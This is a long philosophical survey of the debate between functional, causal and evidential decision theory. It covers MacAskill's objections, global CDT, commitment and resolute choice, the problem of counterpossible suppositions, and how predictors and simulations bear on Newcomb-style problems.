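When philosophers discuss CDT and EDT, they usually mean criteria of rightness. An agent could always choose rightly by CDT's standard without having heard of CDT. MacAskill couldn't tell what Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to assess. They most often argue that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want over their lives, which is a claim about procedures. They then seem to count an act as right because the best procedure would output it. Rule-consequentialists similarly choose a set of rules by its consequences and judge acts by those rules,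 so the right act needn't have the best consequences. On this reading, FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, and MacAskill finds it odd that a whole paper compares them as rivals.

Demski replied in the comments that UDT is the more concrete theory, and that it clearly ranks whole policies, by their expected utility under the agent's prior. MacAskill had already objected to a short version of this answer. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found she prefers hummus. If she goes by her prior, she will order avocado, which is silly. Demski answered that a policy can take account of what she finds out. Say she was 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0:

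Always order avocado: 0.7

Always order hummus: 0.3

Order whichever she turns out to prefer: 1

Under the policy that is best by her prior, she orders hummus. Ranking policies by the prior and ranking acts by current beliefs give different results only in special cases, such as transparent Newcomb, where a predictor reacts to the policy. This answers the sandwich example. But MacAskill could accept UDT's ranking of policies and still hold that an agent who sees a full box acts wrongly by leaving the $1,000 behind.

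### Global causal decision theory

A causalist can say this under MacAskill's own proposal, *global CDT*, which applies CDT to anything one might want to judge, including acts, characters, dispositions and rules. The right one of each kind is the one with the best expected causal consequences.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, with the same figures as before, the expected cost is $10,990 for someone disposed to pay and $990,000 for someone disposed to refuse, so a disposition to pay is the right one to have before the driver arrives. At the cash machine, handing over $1,000 gains the hitchhiker nothing, so paying is the wrong act. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because one verdict is about a disposition and the other is about an act. He says the same of the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, provided that the games repeat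 or that other people can tell what sort of person one is.

Telling the hitchhiker to become someone who will act wrongly can be useful, because she never has to follow the verdicts on her disposition and her act at the same time. In the desert she can still affect her disposition, but once she is in the city she can only choose her act. An AI designer is in the same position as the hitchhiker in the desert.

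Schmied thinks global CDT fails in a version of counterfactual mugging where the coin's result was fixed from the start. An agent that hears about the game only after learning that the coin landed tails finds that a disposition to pay costs $100 and brings nothing, because the coin could never have landed heads. Before learning the result, the agent would have valued the same disposition at $4,950. So global CDT leads to UDT's answer only if the agent forms the disposition before learning the result.

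### One question or two

In an online discussion of the disagreement, Bensinger disputed the idea that philosophers and MIRI are asking different questions. He argued that what makes a decision good is the same question for an AI as for a brain, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, though they add by different methods. He also said that MIRI's researchers care mainly about the criterion of rightness. They called their theory "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because it specifies which outputs an agent should produce and leaves open how to compute them. Philosophers also write down procedures, as Joyce did for Death in Damascus.

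If Bensinger is right about what MIRI's researchers meant, they and causalists give different answers to the same question about which choices are right. But the researchers support their answer by pointing to how well different procedures do, and causalists can question whether that is evidence about which criterion of right choice is correct.

Bensinger's main opponent in the discussion did question it. He was sympathetic to CDT as a criterion, but he didn't think anyone should build AI systems that always act as CDT recommends. He argued that getting from the failure of CDT as a procedure to its falsehood as a criterion takes an argument like this:

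1. Agents that run CDT get less over their lifetimes than agents that run certain other procedures.
2. Agents should run the procedure that gets them the most.
3. So agents should not run CDT.
4. If agents should not run a procedure, the matching criterion is false.
5. So CDT is false as a criterion.

A causalist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. A criterion is *self-effacing* if, by its own standard, agents should not try to follow it. Many people think utilitarianism is self-effacing, but few think this alone refutes it.

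Bensinger's opponent put more weight on another principle, that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse. FDT agents violate this principle, most dramatically in the Bomb case. CDT satisfies it as a criterion, but is self-effacing. Bensinger replied that a CDT agent who could rewrite itself would choose to violate the principle in future, and that this should make the principle less attractive. His opponent agreed that the agent would rewrite itself this way, but saw nothing odd in a rational agent arranging to act irrationally later. He admitted that he had only his intuitions to support his ranking of the principles.

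Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on the FairBot theorems, thinks much of the dispute is about words. Schmied quotes him as tracing it partly to the question "What do concepts like 'right' mean?" Christiano expects most causalists to accept that they ought to become a more successful kind of person if given the chance, even if they would then no longer act rightly by their own standard. Causalists and defenders of FDT would then choose to become similar agents, and would disagree only about whether to call those agents' later acts right. But this assumes that both have time to prepare. If they met transparent Newcomb without warning, they would also act differently, with the causalist taking both boxes and the FDT agent taking one.

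### Testing decision theories like medicines

Bensinger places MIRI's work in a philosophical tradition. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) traces this tradition through Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham, who wanted a closer connection between being rational and doing well. Greene compares a decision theorist to a researcher who tests whether a drug works.

An experiment measures how one thing depends on another, so the experimenter has to decide what to vary. In Newcomb's problem, one experiment varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Another varies the agent's decision theory, and the predictor responds to each agent. Agents who one-box then tend to get $1,000,000, while those who two-box tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks someone can favour one-boxing while sharing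 CDT's general aims.

The results are the same when both boxes are transparent. In the smoking lesion case, neither the act nor the agent's theory affects who has the lesion, so an agent who gives up smoking only loses the pleasure of it. Varying the agent's theory therefore supports the same choices as FDT in all three cases.

Greene sets conditions on his imaginary experiments. The agent's credences must match the real chances, it must have unlimited capacity to think, and nobody may reward or punish it just for following a particular theory. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, that would not count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug would not count against the drug.

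Greene justifies varying theories rather than acts by arguing that bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all keep an agent from its goals, but it would be odd if the agent's rationality were a further obstacle. In a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the collection that includes Greene's essay, Spencer says that most contributors defend the orthodox view that rationality applies first to choices. Greene and Chrisoula Andreou explore the rival view that it applies first to dispositions to choose.

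Greene's approach supports FDT only up to a point. His experiment begins when the agent can adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect the forecast. Greene holds that an experiment that began earlier would test an "agent generator" rather than the agent's rationality. An FDT agent takes one box however old the forecast is, as long as the predictor modelled its decision function, so Bensinger can't cite Greene to support one-boxing when the forecast predates the agent. However, an AI company is an agent generator, so its engineers have good reason to ask how well an agent generator does, even though Greene sets that question aside.

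### Son of CDT

Causalists who agree that agents shouldn't run CDT need to say what they should run instead. One candidate is son of CDT, the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates it with Newcomb's problem. The new agent takes one box if the predictor bases its forecast on the new code, but both boxes if the forecast was made before the rewrite, as a commenter on the essay *Can you control the past* points out.

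Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail relied on this gap. A case with two blackmailers shows how strange the resulting agent is. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. Two blackmailers each know a secret whose exposure would cost the agent $10,000, and each may demand $1,000 to keep quiet. Both can predict the agent perfectly from its code. Each makes the threat only after forecasting that the agent would pay, and carries it out if the agent refuses. Early copied the agent's code at 6 a.m., and Late will copy it at 8 a.m. Let q be the agent's credence that Early has already forecast payment. These are the agent's expected results from each blackmailer:

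| | Become an agent that pays | Become an agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −$1,000 × q | −$10,000 × q |
| Late | −$1,000 | $0 |

The agent therefore rewrites itself to pay Early and refuse Late, though they make identical demands. Early can predict this from the 6 a.m. code, so Early makes the threat and collects $1,000. An agent already running FDT at 6 a.m. would refuse both blackmailers, and since both would foresee this, neither would make a threat.

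The dividing line is whether the rewrite affects the forecast, although people usually describe it as the time of the rewrite. If a third blackmailer the following week finds a backup of the 6 a.m. code, the new agent will pay that blackmailer too, because the rewrite didn't change the backup.

Bensinger calls the successor to causal decision theory (CDT) a "strange frankenstein theory". He imagines ten people who can each stay home and watch a film or go out and vote, where voting is worthwhile only if all ten do it. He says that a woman who switched from CDT to its successor at 20 would take account of similarities she and her friends developed the following summer, but not those they developed growing up together. His opponent doubts that she would take account of either, since changing herself wouldn't cause her friends to vote. The opponent seems to be right unless her friends vote because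 of how she changed. If he is right, the successor theory ignores even more correlations than Bensinger supposed.

### What a designer would build

Designers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the right code before an agent runs. Suppose a causalist programmer will install one program on two machines that will then play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Her choice determines what both machines do, and two cooperators do better than two defectors, so she writes a program that cooperates. If predictors are going to read the code, she also makes the program take one box, and if blackmailers are going to read it, she makes it refuse to pay. Programmers who accept EDT or FDT would do the same.

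If the programmer gave both machines CDT and let them rewrite themselves after starting up, both would still defect, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example. The programmer and the machines apply the same criterion but control different things. Bensinger's opponent thought the rival criteria would mostly agree about what to build, so which one is true might matter little in practice.

MacAskill doubts that FDT is the best answer to the design question. He says the best procedure depends on what the world is like, and he would not want his child to follow FDT in a world where people burn FDT agents at the stake. He also thinks no one could run CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, because human brains can't handle the calculations. The best program for an AI would depend on its computing resources and on many particular facts, and would be far messier than any of the three theories. Soares and Fallenstein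 also thought their ideal procedure could never run, so the objection about computation counts only against treating FDT as a finished design.

Another of MacAskill's examples is less convincing. He says that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. This hope shows only that it would be good news to learn that she follows EDT. If he could *choose* her decision theory, his choice would not affect her genes, so by CDT's standard he should let her follow CDT and enjoy smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same mistake when they support FDT by saying that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows it. A causalist designer should ask what installing a theory would cause, which may differ from what it would be nice to learn about an agent.

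Designers who accept different criteria stop agreeing if someone has predicted what the designers themselves will do. Suppose a blackmailer studied the programmers last year, predicted what code they would write, and will threaten their AI only if he predicted that it would pay. A causalist programmer writes code that pays this blackmailer, because she can't change the prediction, while a programmer who follows FDT writes code that refuses. Choosing a design is itself an act, so the dispute about which acts are right also applies to the choice of design. This case is more far-fetched than the others, because a team of programmers is much harder to predict than a program one has a copy of.

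When outsiders can read an agent's code, a causalist has reason to build an agent that behaves much as FDT recommends. This isn't a reason to prefer FDT in particular, because updateless versions of CDT and EDT lead to many of the same choices, as do some of the changes to an agent's desires that Schwarz proposed.

### Resolute choice and the promise to one's past self

People can't rewrite their code, but they can make up their minds in advance. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, distinguishes two ways to do this. A precommitment device changes the situation, for example by attaching a large penalty to backing out. *Resoluteness* is a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what one now prefers. Her example is someone who wants a comfortable retirement but would always rather start saving with the next pay cheque. If she acts on that preference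 every month, she never saves, though at every point she would prefer saving a little each month to never saving. If it can be rational to be resolute, she can decide to save and then do it, without paying for a device to force her.

Andreou also doubts that acts and procedures are as easy to separate as people often assume, because what someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. She suggests that verdicts on acts and procedures won't conflict if we judge both the same way, either as wholes or moment by moment. For the hitchhiker, getting a lift and then paying is better as a whole than being left in the desert. From the moment the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, keeping the money is better, and so is switching to a procedure that keeps it.

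In 1990 McClennen argued that rational agents are resolute. As Greene describes the theory, an agent who realizes before the prediction is made that one-boxing is the best plan resolves to one-box, and later does so. An agent who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her has made no resolution, so she takes both. Gauthier's theory has a similar weakness, because he held that an agent should do what was part of the best plan at some earlier time but didn't specify which time.

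By 1993 Gauthier had retreated to the view that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker still pays, because being rescued and paying is better than being left behind. But under the new rule an agent usually shouldn't carry out a threat that has failed to deter anyone, because doing so would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

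Meacham's theory, published in 2010, doesn't require the agent to have made a resolution. The agent does what it *would* have bound itself to do, judging by its initial credences before it had any evidence. This is close to UDT. Greene argues that the theory must use causal expected utility, or agents will give up smoking in the lesion case, but that this causes trouble in Newcomb's problem. Let s be the agent's initial credence that it is living before the prediction, and suppose the predictor is perfect. Binding itself to take one box gains the agent $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses it $1,000 otherwise, so it should do this only if

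999,000 × s > 1,000 × (1 − s)

which means that s must be above 0.001. It is hard to see what credence an agent with no evidence at all should have about today's date. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem, because it relies on logical dependence and not on time.

Schmied's *commitment theory*, published in July 2026, is related to these proposals. He asks the reader to make one "great commitment", to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Unlike McClennen's resolutions, this covers situations the agent never foresaw. The agent still uses CDT or EDT to work out what depends on its choice. The commitment replaces only FDT's updatelessness, which becomes a kind of loyalty to one's past self. A hitchhiker who has made the commitment pays the driver while thinking that paying is irrational. Schmied compares this to deciding in the evening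 to get up early and then getting up despite not feeling like it.

Commitment theory has the same gap as son of CDT, because a commitment made today can't affect yesterday's predictions. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted them accurately enough to tell whether they would make the commitment. It could matter more for an AI system if someone has kept a copy of an earlier version. It's also unclear what the agent has committed to. One reader asked whether he had just bound himself to always demand $9 in an ultimatum game, where two players split $10 and both get nothing if they can't agree. Whether that is a good commitment depends on what the other player has committed to, which is the problem of commitment races again.

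Schmied suggested that decision theory studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational. Dai objected that this conceded too much. He didn't want to accept it before ruling out a more elegant account on which we should simply do what is rational at all times, though he said he was confused about what "rational" means. He cared more about getting that concept right than about making UDT's advice easier to accept. Schmied replied that one could instead say rationality has two sides, one for choosing and one for keeping commitments. He had meant his framing mainly as a way to talk to people who find FDT absurd, and he thought Dai's side was closer to the truth.

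## Can an agent suppose that its own function returned something else?

An FDT agent choosing between one box and two has to work out what would follow if its decision function returned each answer. But a mathematical function's output for a given input could not have been different. If the function returns "one box", then "if the function returned 'two boxes', the opaque box would be empty" is a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" clause could not be true. Kocurek reports that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. The difficulty affects every recommendation FDT makes, because each decision compares at least two outputs and all but one are impossible.

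Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causalists have the same problem, because CDT asks an agent to imagine its physical act changing while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, in a passage that the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). When a causalist imagines taking one box, she imagines having a decision function that outputs one-boxing, which is possible. CDT has trouble when an agent is sure that the past and the laws of nature determine her choice, as in Ahmed's betting cases, but in other cases it does not need her to suppose anything impossible.

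### What follows from a falsehood in mathematics

Schwarz starts with the way mathematicians suppose impossible things. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work like this, supposing that the function returned "two boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars, so the agent couldn't calculate an expected utility. The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem rely on a similar feature of logic.

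The agent could instead imagine the nearest world in which the false claim holds, without deriving everything that follows from it. MacAskill doubts that this helps, because the laws of nature rely on mathematics. A world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might have no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a short online essay, suggests using the explosion of consequences as a test. If the function really returns "one box", then everything is provable in the imagined world where it returns "two boxes", and the agent can discard that world as contaminated. This leaves only the world where FDT recommends what it actually recommends. The essay says this probably won't work, partly because failing to find a proof that a world is consistent doesn't show that it is contaminated. A more basic fault is that the test picks out whatever the function returns, good or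 bad, so it can't be used to work out what the function *ought* to return.

Even if an agent could keep the contradictions from spreading, its revised credences might break the laws of probability. Schwarz assumes that the agent stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, since an agent that isn't sure whether 0 = 1 can't calculate anything. Those axioms entail that the function returns "one box". A statement is at least as probable as anything that entails it, so the agent's credence that the function returns "one box" must be 1. But the agent has supposed that it returns "two boxes", which makes that credence 0. This is one reason he doubts that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT.

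Incoherent credences can be useful. A logical inductor can be nearly sure of the axioms and still unsure about a distant digit of π. But it is unsure only about things it hasn't worked out yet, while an FDT agent may have to suppose something it knows is false.

It's also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. People usually suppose particular events, such as someone striking a match at noon, but a claim about what FDT returns for a given input isn't tied to a time or place and applies to every FDT agent there has ever been. Schwarz asks what happens to the function's other outputs. An FDT agent might wonder whether to leave a $10 tip in a restaurant it will never visit again, when tipping gives it no pleasure. If supposing "don't tip" also changes what the function returns in Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent seems to lose its rescue from the desert by keeping the $10. It would then tip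 because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Holding the other outputs fixed avoids this, but then the agent has to imagine a function whose output changes for only one input.

He wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares chose an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes two boxes here", which is possible because such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain it follows FDT and holds this fixed whatever else it supposes. He says they don't explain why.

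### Two meanings of "the agent's algorithm"

Kocurek develops this question into a full reply on FDT's behalf. Although he is a causalist, he grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument and asks whether the theory needs counterpossibles to reach them.

"The agent's algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way as "the number of planets in the solar system". The number of planets could have been nine, because the solar system could have formed differently, but the actual number, eight, could not have been nine. On what philosophers call the *de re* reading, "the agent's algorithm" means the particular function that the agent actually uses, which could not have returned anything else. On the *de dicto* reading, it means whatever algorithm the agent has in the situation being imagined. The agent then asks what would happen if it had an algorithm that returned "two boxes", which is possible.

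Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading is enough to get the answers FDT's defenders want. If the agent's algorithm had returned "two boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen it, so the agent should take one box. If it had returned "Aleppo", Death's book would have listed Aleppo, so the agent should stay in Damascus and avoid the journey. A lesion present from birth would be there whatever the algorithm recommended, so the agent should smoke.

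Schwarz doesn't discuss the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where the two readings can lead to different choices. On the *de re* reading, both prisoners compute the same function, so their outputs change together. On the *de dicto* reading, whether the copy changes too depends on why the agent has a different algorithm. If the programmer wrote different code for both prisoners, the copy changes too. If a fault altered only the agent's machine, the copy stays as it was, and the agent should defect, as it would under the updateless version of CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe. Holding the function fixed ensures that the copies change together, which may be the reason Schwarz was looking for.

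Kocurek points out that most people don't know which function describes the way they decide. If an agent thinks its algorithm is either f, which returns "one box", or g, which returns "two boxes", it can suppose that the answer is "two boxes" just by supposing that its algorithm is g. The impossible supposition matters only for agents that meet a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness, which means that they stay certain their algorithm is the one they actually have, whatever they suppose about its output. Given this condition and a few modest assumptions, the two readings amount to the same thing, and the problem of counterpossibles returns.

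A person might meet the condition after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans, or by becoming convinced that she would follow a certain decision theory whatever it recommended. The assumption is more natural for an AI that can read its own source code, the kind of agent MIRI had in mind. But to meet the condition, the AI must also refuse to imagine having different code. An AI that knows its code can still imagine this, just as someone who knows that she was born in Paris can imagine having been born in Tokyo.

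An earlier proposal tries to change all copies of the function together without supposing anything impossible. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) suggests that the agent look for a similar function f′ that actually returns the other answer, then imagine f′ in place of f everywhere that f matters, including in the predictor's model. Leong leaves open how similar f′ has to be, and the agent still needs to know where to make the replacement.

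Leong also describes this kind of reasoning as forgetting. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million must be a one-boxer, so only one choice is consistent with what it knows. To have a real decision, it must set aside what it knows about its choice, and therefore also that the box is full. It can then compare agents that see a full box and take $1,000,000 with agents that see an empty one and take $1,000.

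But the agent can forget too much. Suppose one-boxers later get to choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten it prefers more money can't tell what it would choose later. Leong solves this by comparing plans that cover all three choices, and the best plan is to take both boxes and then the $10 million. He concludes that the main difficulty is knowing which information to erase, and he doesn't have a general method for that.

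### Impossible suppositions as changes of meaning

An agent that holds its code fixed still needs counterpossibles. Kocurek thinks philosophers have the tools to handle them. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to the actual world. Others add nodes for mathematical facts to causal graphs, much as FDT does. Logicians are still working on the subject, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

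The approach he prefers treats an impossible supposition as a shift in what words mean. Someone who says "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" may only be imagining that we still used "planet" as people did before 2006, without imagining any change in Pluto itself. Similarly, an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood can look for a pair, consisting of a possible world and another interpretation of the mathematical terms, that makes the supposition true. It then checks whether the rest of the conditional is true for the same pair.

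This helps with the worry about incoherent credences. Suppose an agent interprets "not" so that A and "not A" can both be true, and is certain of "A and not A". A theorist describing this agent still uses "not" in the ordinary way. In the theorist's language, the agent gives no credence to A being both true and false, so its credences obey the laws of probability. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have shown that for a simple language of conditionals, this method produces the same logic as impossible worlds, though the two differ in richer languages.

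It also suggests how an agent could discover which counterpossibles are true, since people are fairly good at reasoning about other interpretations of their words. But there are a great many interpretations, and *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several for the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The plus sign could mean ordinary addition with an exception for this one pair of numbers. Adding 1 to 6288 and then adding 1047 would still give 7336, so the answer to a longer sum would depend on how the numbers were grouped. The plus sign could also mean subtraction, or "1048" could name a different number, or everything to the right of the equals sign could be in base 16. Each interpretation has different consequences for other sums. Someone who supposes that FDT recommends two boxes has a similar range of interpretations to choose from.

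Kocurek accepts that the reasonable interpretations depend on the context, and that in a sense the problem "lingers". Choosing a world is as much of a problem as choosing an interpretation. Changing what "FDT" means doesn't change where the money is, so the agent has to pair the new meaning with a world in which the predictor forecast something else. To choose that world, the agent has to know what depends on the function's output, which is what FDT needed a theory of counterpossibles to determine.

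He doubts that any single ranking of worlds or dependence graph suits every case. He suggests developing rankings or graphs for particular applications, or letting artificial agents learn by ordinary machine learning which ones yield the most utility in typical situations. Such agents might do well in practice, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision theory because they thought good results in familiar situations were weak evidence of how an agent would do in unfamiliar ones.

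### When do two devices run the same algorithm?

An FDT agent also needs to know which physical systems compute its function. Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators to explain subjunctive dependence, and MacAskill uses another pair to attack it. One of his is an ordinary calculator, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. For 6288 + 1048 it shows −7336. If the minus sign means "negative" there, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm, but if it means "positive", the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation.

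He thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator runs. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would then depend on an arbitrary choice about how to read the predictor's symbols. If any reading is allowed, some process in the US economy might match the agent's function. An agent that imagined a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, although the economy has nothing to do with its choice.

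*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, proposes a version of FDT that doesn't require a definition of "the same algorithm". Two functions f and g are *isomorphic* if relabelling the inputs and outputs turns one into the other:

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

Here φ is a reversible relabelling. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and flips the sign of each output, so the two are isomorphic whatever the minus sign means. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog gave a similar answer, based on the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation. This seems to resolve the calculator case, because an FDT agent only has to know that the two displays would change together, which they would on either reading of the minus sign.

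The US economy calls for a further restriction. In the pragmatic version, an isomorphism counts only if the agent can exploit it, which means understanding it well enough to gain by acting on it. Nobody has found an isomorphism of that kind between a person's brain and the economy. The agent proceeds in four steps:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and the expected utility of doing that.
2. It looks for isomorphisms between its own decision process and other things in the world. It can compare code, for instance, or feed both processes many inputs and try to make them give different answers.
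3. For each isomorphism, it finds the choice that would be best if the other process followed suit, allowing for the chance that the isomorphism isn't real.
4. It makes the best of these choices if that beats the CDT figure from step 1. Otherwise it follows CDT.

Under CDT, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is worth $501,000 to an agent that is 50% confident that the opaque box is full. If the agent is sure that the predictor simulated it, taking one box is worth $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

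As stated, though, the procedure can fail. An agent that starts out more than 99.9% confident that the box is full will value taking both at more than $1,000,000. It will then follow CDT, and so will the simulation, so the predictor will leave the box empty. The agent should compare both options using the same beliefs about the predictor. A different weakness, acknowledged in the post, is that a predictor could defeat the agent by rewarding it for choosing its second-best option.

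Even with isomorphisms, the agent must reason from false premises, because it still considers choices it won't make. The post proposes fixing in advance which inferences the agent may draw, so that it never derives a contradiction, from which anything would follow.

### Predictors who don't run a copy

A predictor may know very little about the agent. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor goes by nationality. The predictor might instead know what the agent did in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to make it harder to leave behind. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT treats their success as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill argues that the vast majority of ways to predict someone's choice are like this, although one-boxing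 in Newcomb's problem was supposed to be a reason to accept FDT. He calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note" as long as it lacks an account of subjunctive dependence.

Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in these cases, as some already do when the predictor goes by eye colour. MacAskill answers that this gives up much of the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. A defender of FDT can reply that it should. Someone who would smoke in the lesion case already accepts that some correlations with her choice are irrelevant, and a correlation with nationality seems to be one of them.

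He also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. If a physical process, like the lesion, inclines people to one-box and also leads to money being in the box, FDT recommends taking both boxes. But if the process were made gradually more complicated until it amounted to a predictor studying the agent, at some point a tiny physical change would have to switch the recommendation to taking one box.

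*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* agrees, and adds that the advice can switch more than once. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who relies on nationality. It usually takes both against a shrewd judge of character, who usually foresees this. It takes one box against a full simulation, but if it is clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and both in reality.

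Any theory's advice has to switch somewhere. EDT switches from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, where the two options are almost equally good, so a small mistake there costs little. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the relative value of the options jumps much more when FDT switches. With a predictor who is 95% accurate, taking one box goes from being $1,000 worse than taking both to being $899,000 better once the dependence holds. Degrees of dependence would make this change gradual, but nobody has defined them.

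The same question arises for Parfit's hitchhiker, which is closer to ordinary life. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another defence of FDT from July 2026, leaves counterpossibles to the experts and argues that FDT is useful because people constantly judge whether others will keep their word. One reader objected that under FDT the hitchhiker wouldn't pay a human driver, because a driver who reads faces isn't running anything close to the hitchhiker's algorithm. When another reader suggested that one human can predict another fairly well, the reply was that FDT considers only whether the driver runs the same algorithm, not how accurate the prediction is.

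That seems too strict, because Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a kind of subjunctive dependence. If the hitchhiker looks honest *because* she has worked out that she will pay, the driver's judgement depends on her decision function, even though the driver doesn't compute it. The judgement doesn't depend on that function if she was just born with an honest face.

### Categories and simulations

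In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that causalists should also ask how the prediction is made. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, religion, ancestry and the books they have read, and some of these differences affect how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor, who might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, is right 80% of the time. Neal says people in this town should take both boxes, because doing so is better whichever of the many possible common causes explains the predictor's success, even though nobody knows which one does.

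To strengthen this intuition, he invents an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor makes a single forecast for everybody. If most people in the population would take one box, everyone's opaque box contains the million, and if most would take both, everyone's is empty. Participants know that the majority is 80%, but not which choice it favours. A participant who thinks of herself as typical, and who starts out with no idea which majority is more likely, can treat her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, her credence that the box is full should be

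0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, taking one box therefore has an expected value of $800,000, and taking both has an expected value of $201,000. Yet everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the "why aren't you rich?" argument against two-boxing doesn't apply. An FDT agent should also take both boxes, unless enough of the population shares its decision function to change the majority.

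Neal thinks that nearly perfect predictions of people would require simulating their thoughts in detail. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, so a participant couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, and the real person gains $1,000,000. If she thinks the two are equally likely, CDT favours one box by

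0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500

This argument for one-boxing doesn't rely on counterpossibles, but it works only if the simulated person cares what happens to the real one. If she doesn't, CDT recommends taking both boxes as usual. Bentham's Bulldog rejects the argument because one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious participant knows she is real. Neal would treat an unconscious simulation like a prediction based on categories and take both boxes.

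He also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. If the real person and the simulations each take one box with probability p, the real person's expected payoff is highest when p is about 0.99983. That is only eight cents more than the payoff from always taking one box, but he thinks it refutes the idea that the real person and the simulations should count as one person who necessarily makes the same choice.

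If Neal is right, CDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem in both kinds of case. They still disagree about predictors who use neither method. Leong points out that a predictor might use high-level reasoning to work out what an agent will do, without running a complete simulation. FairBot does something like this when it searches for a proof about its opponent's code. With such a predictor, there is no simulated agent whose choice could cause the box to be full, so a causalist has no new reason to take one box, but an FDT agent still takes one.

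Predictors of this kind are much easier to imagine for programs than for people. Neal notes that an AI on an ordinary computer would be easy to duplicate, and that running the duplicate in the same artificial environment would predict the AI's choice perfectly. But he thinks the right choice might be different for an AI than for a human. It may depend on whether two identical runs of a program are two conscious beings or one.

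### Correlation or nothing

Most predictors who model an agent have only an approximate model, so FDT requires an account of how one algorithm's output would change if a different algorithm's output did. Bentham's Bulldog asks what would be true of Claude Opus 4.7 if Claude Opus 4.6 returned something else, and doubts that there is an answer.

FDT's defenders could define dependence by correlation. The agent would then ask what it would expect if it learned that its algorithm returned "two boxes". He argues that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that its algorithm returns "one box" is evidence that the agent doesn't have the gene and that the box is full, so the agent takes one box, although FDT's defenders want it to take both.

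The agent also gives up smoking in the lesion case, at least in a version Neal describes. There the lesion affects which decision rule people use, not how much they want to smoke. The tickle defence doesn't help because the agent feels no desire from which it could infer the lesion before deciding.

Counting only correlations between algorithms doesn't solve this. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks whether someone has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her health now depends on an algorithm whose output is correlated with her own, so she again abstains from smoking.

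The alternative is to define dependence by something other than correlation. He argues that not just any similarity can count, since it shouldn't matter whether two agents make the same jokes, and he can't see what else could. He says that, except for algorithms whose outputs always agree, FDT is "a collection of suggestions".

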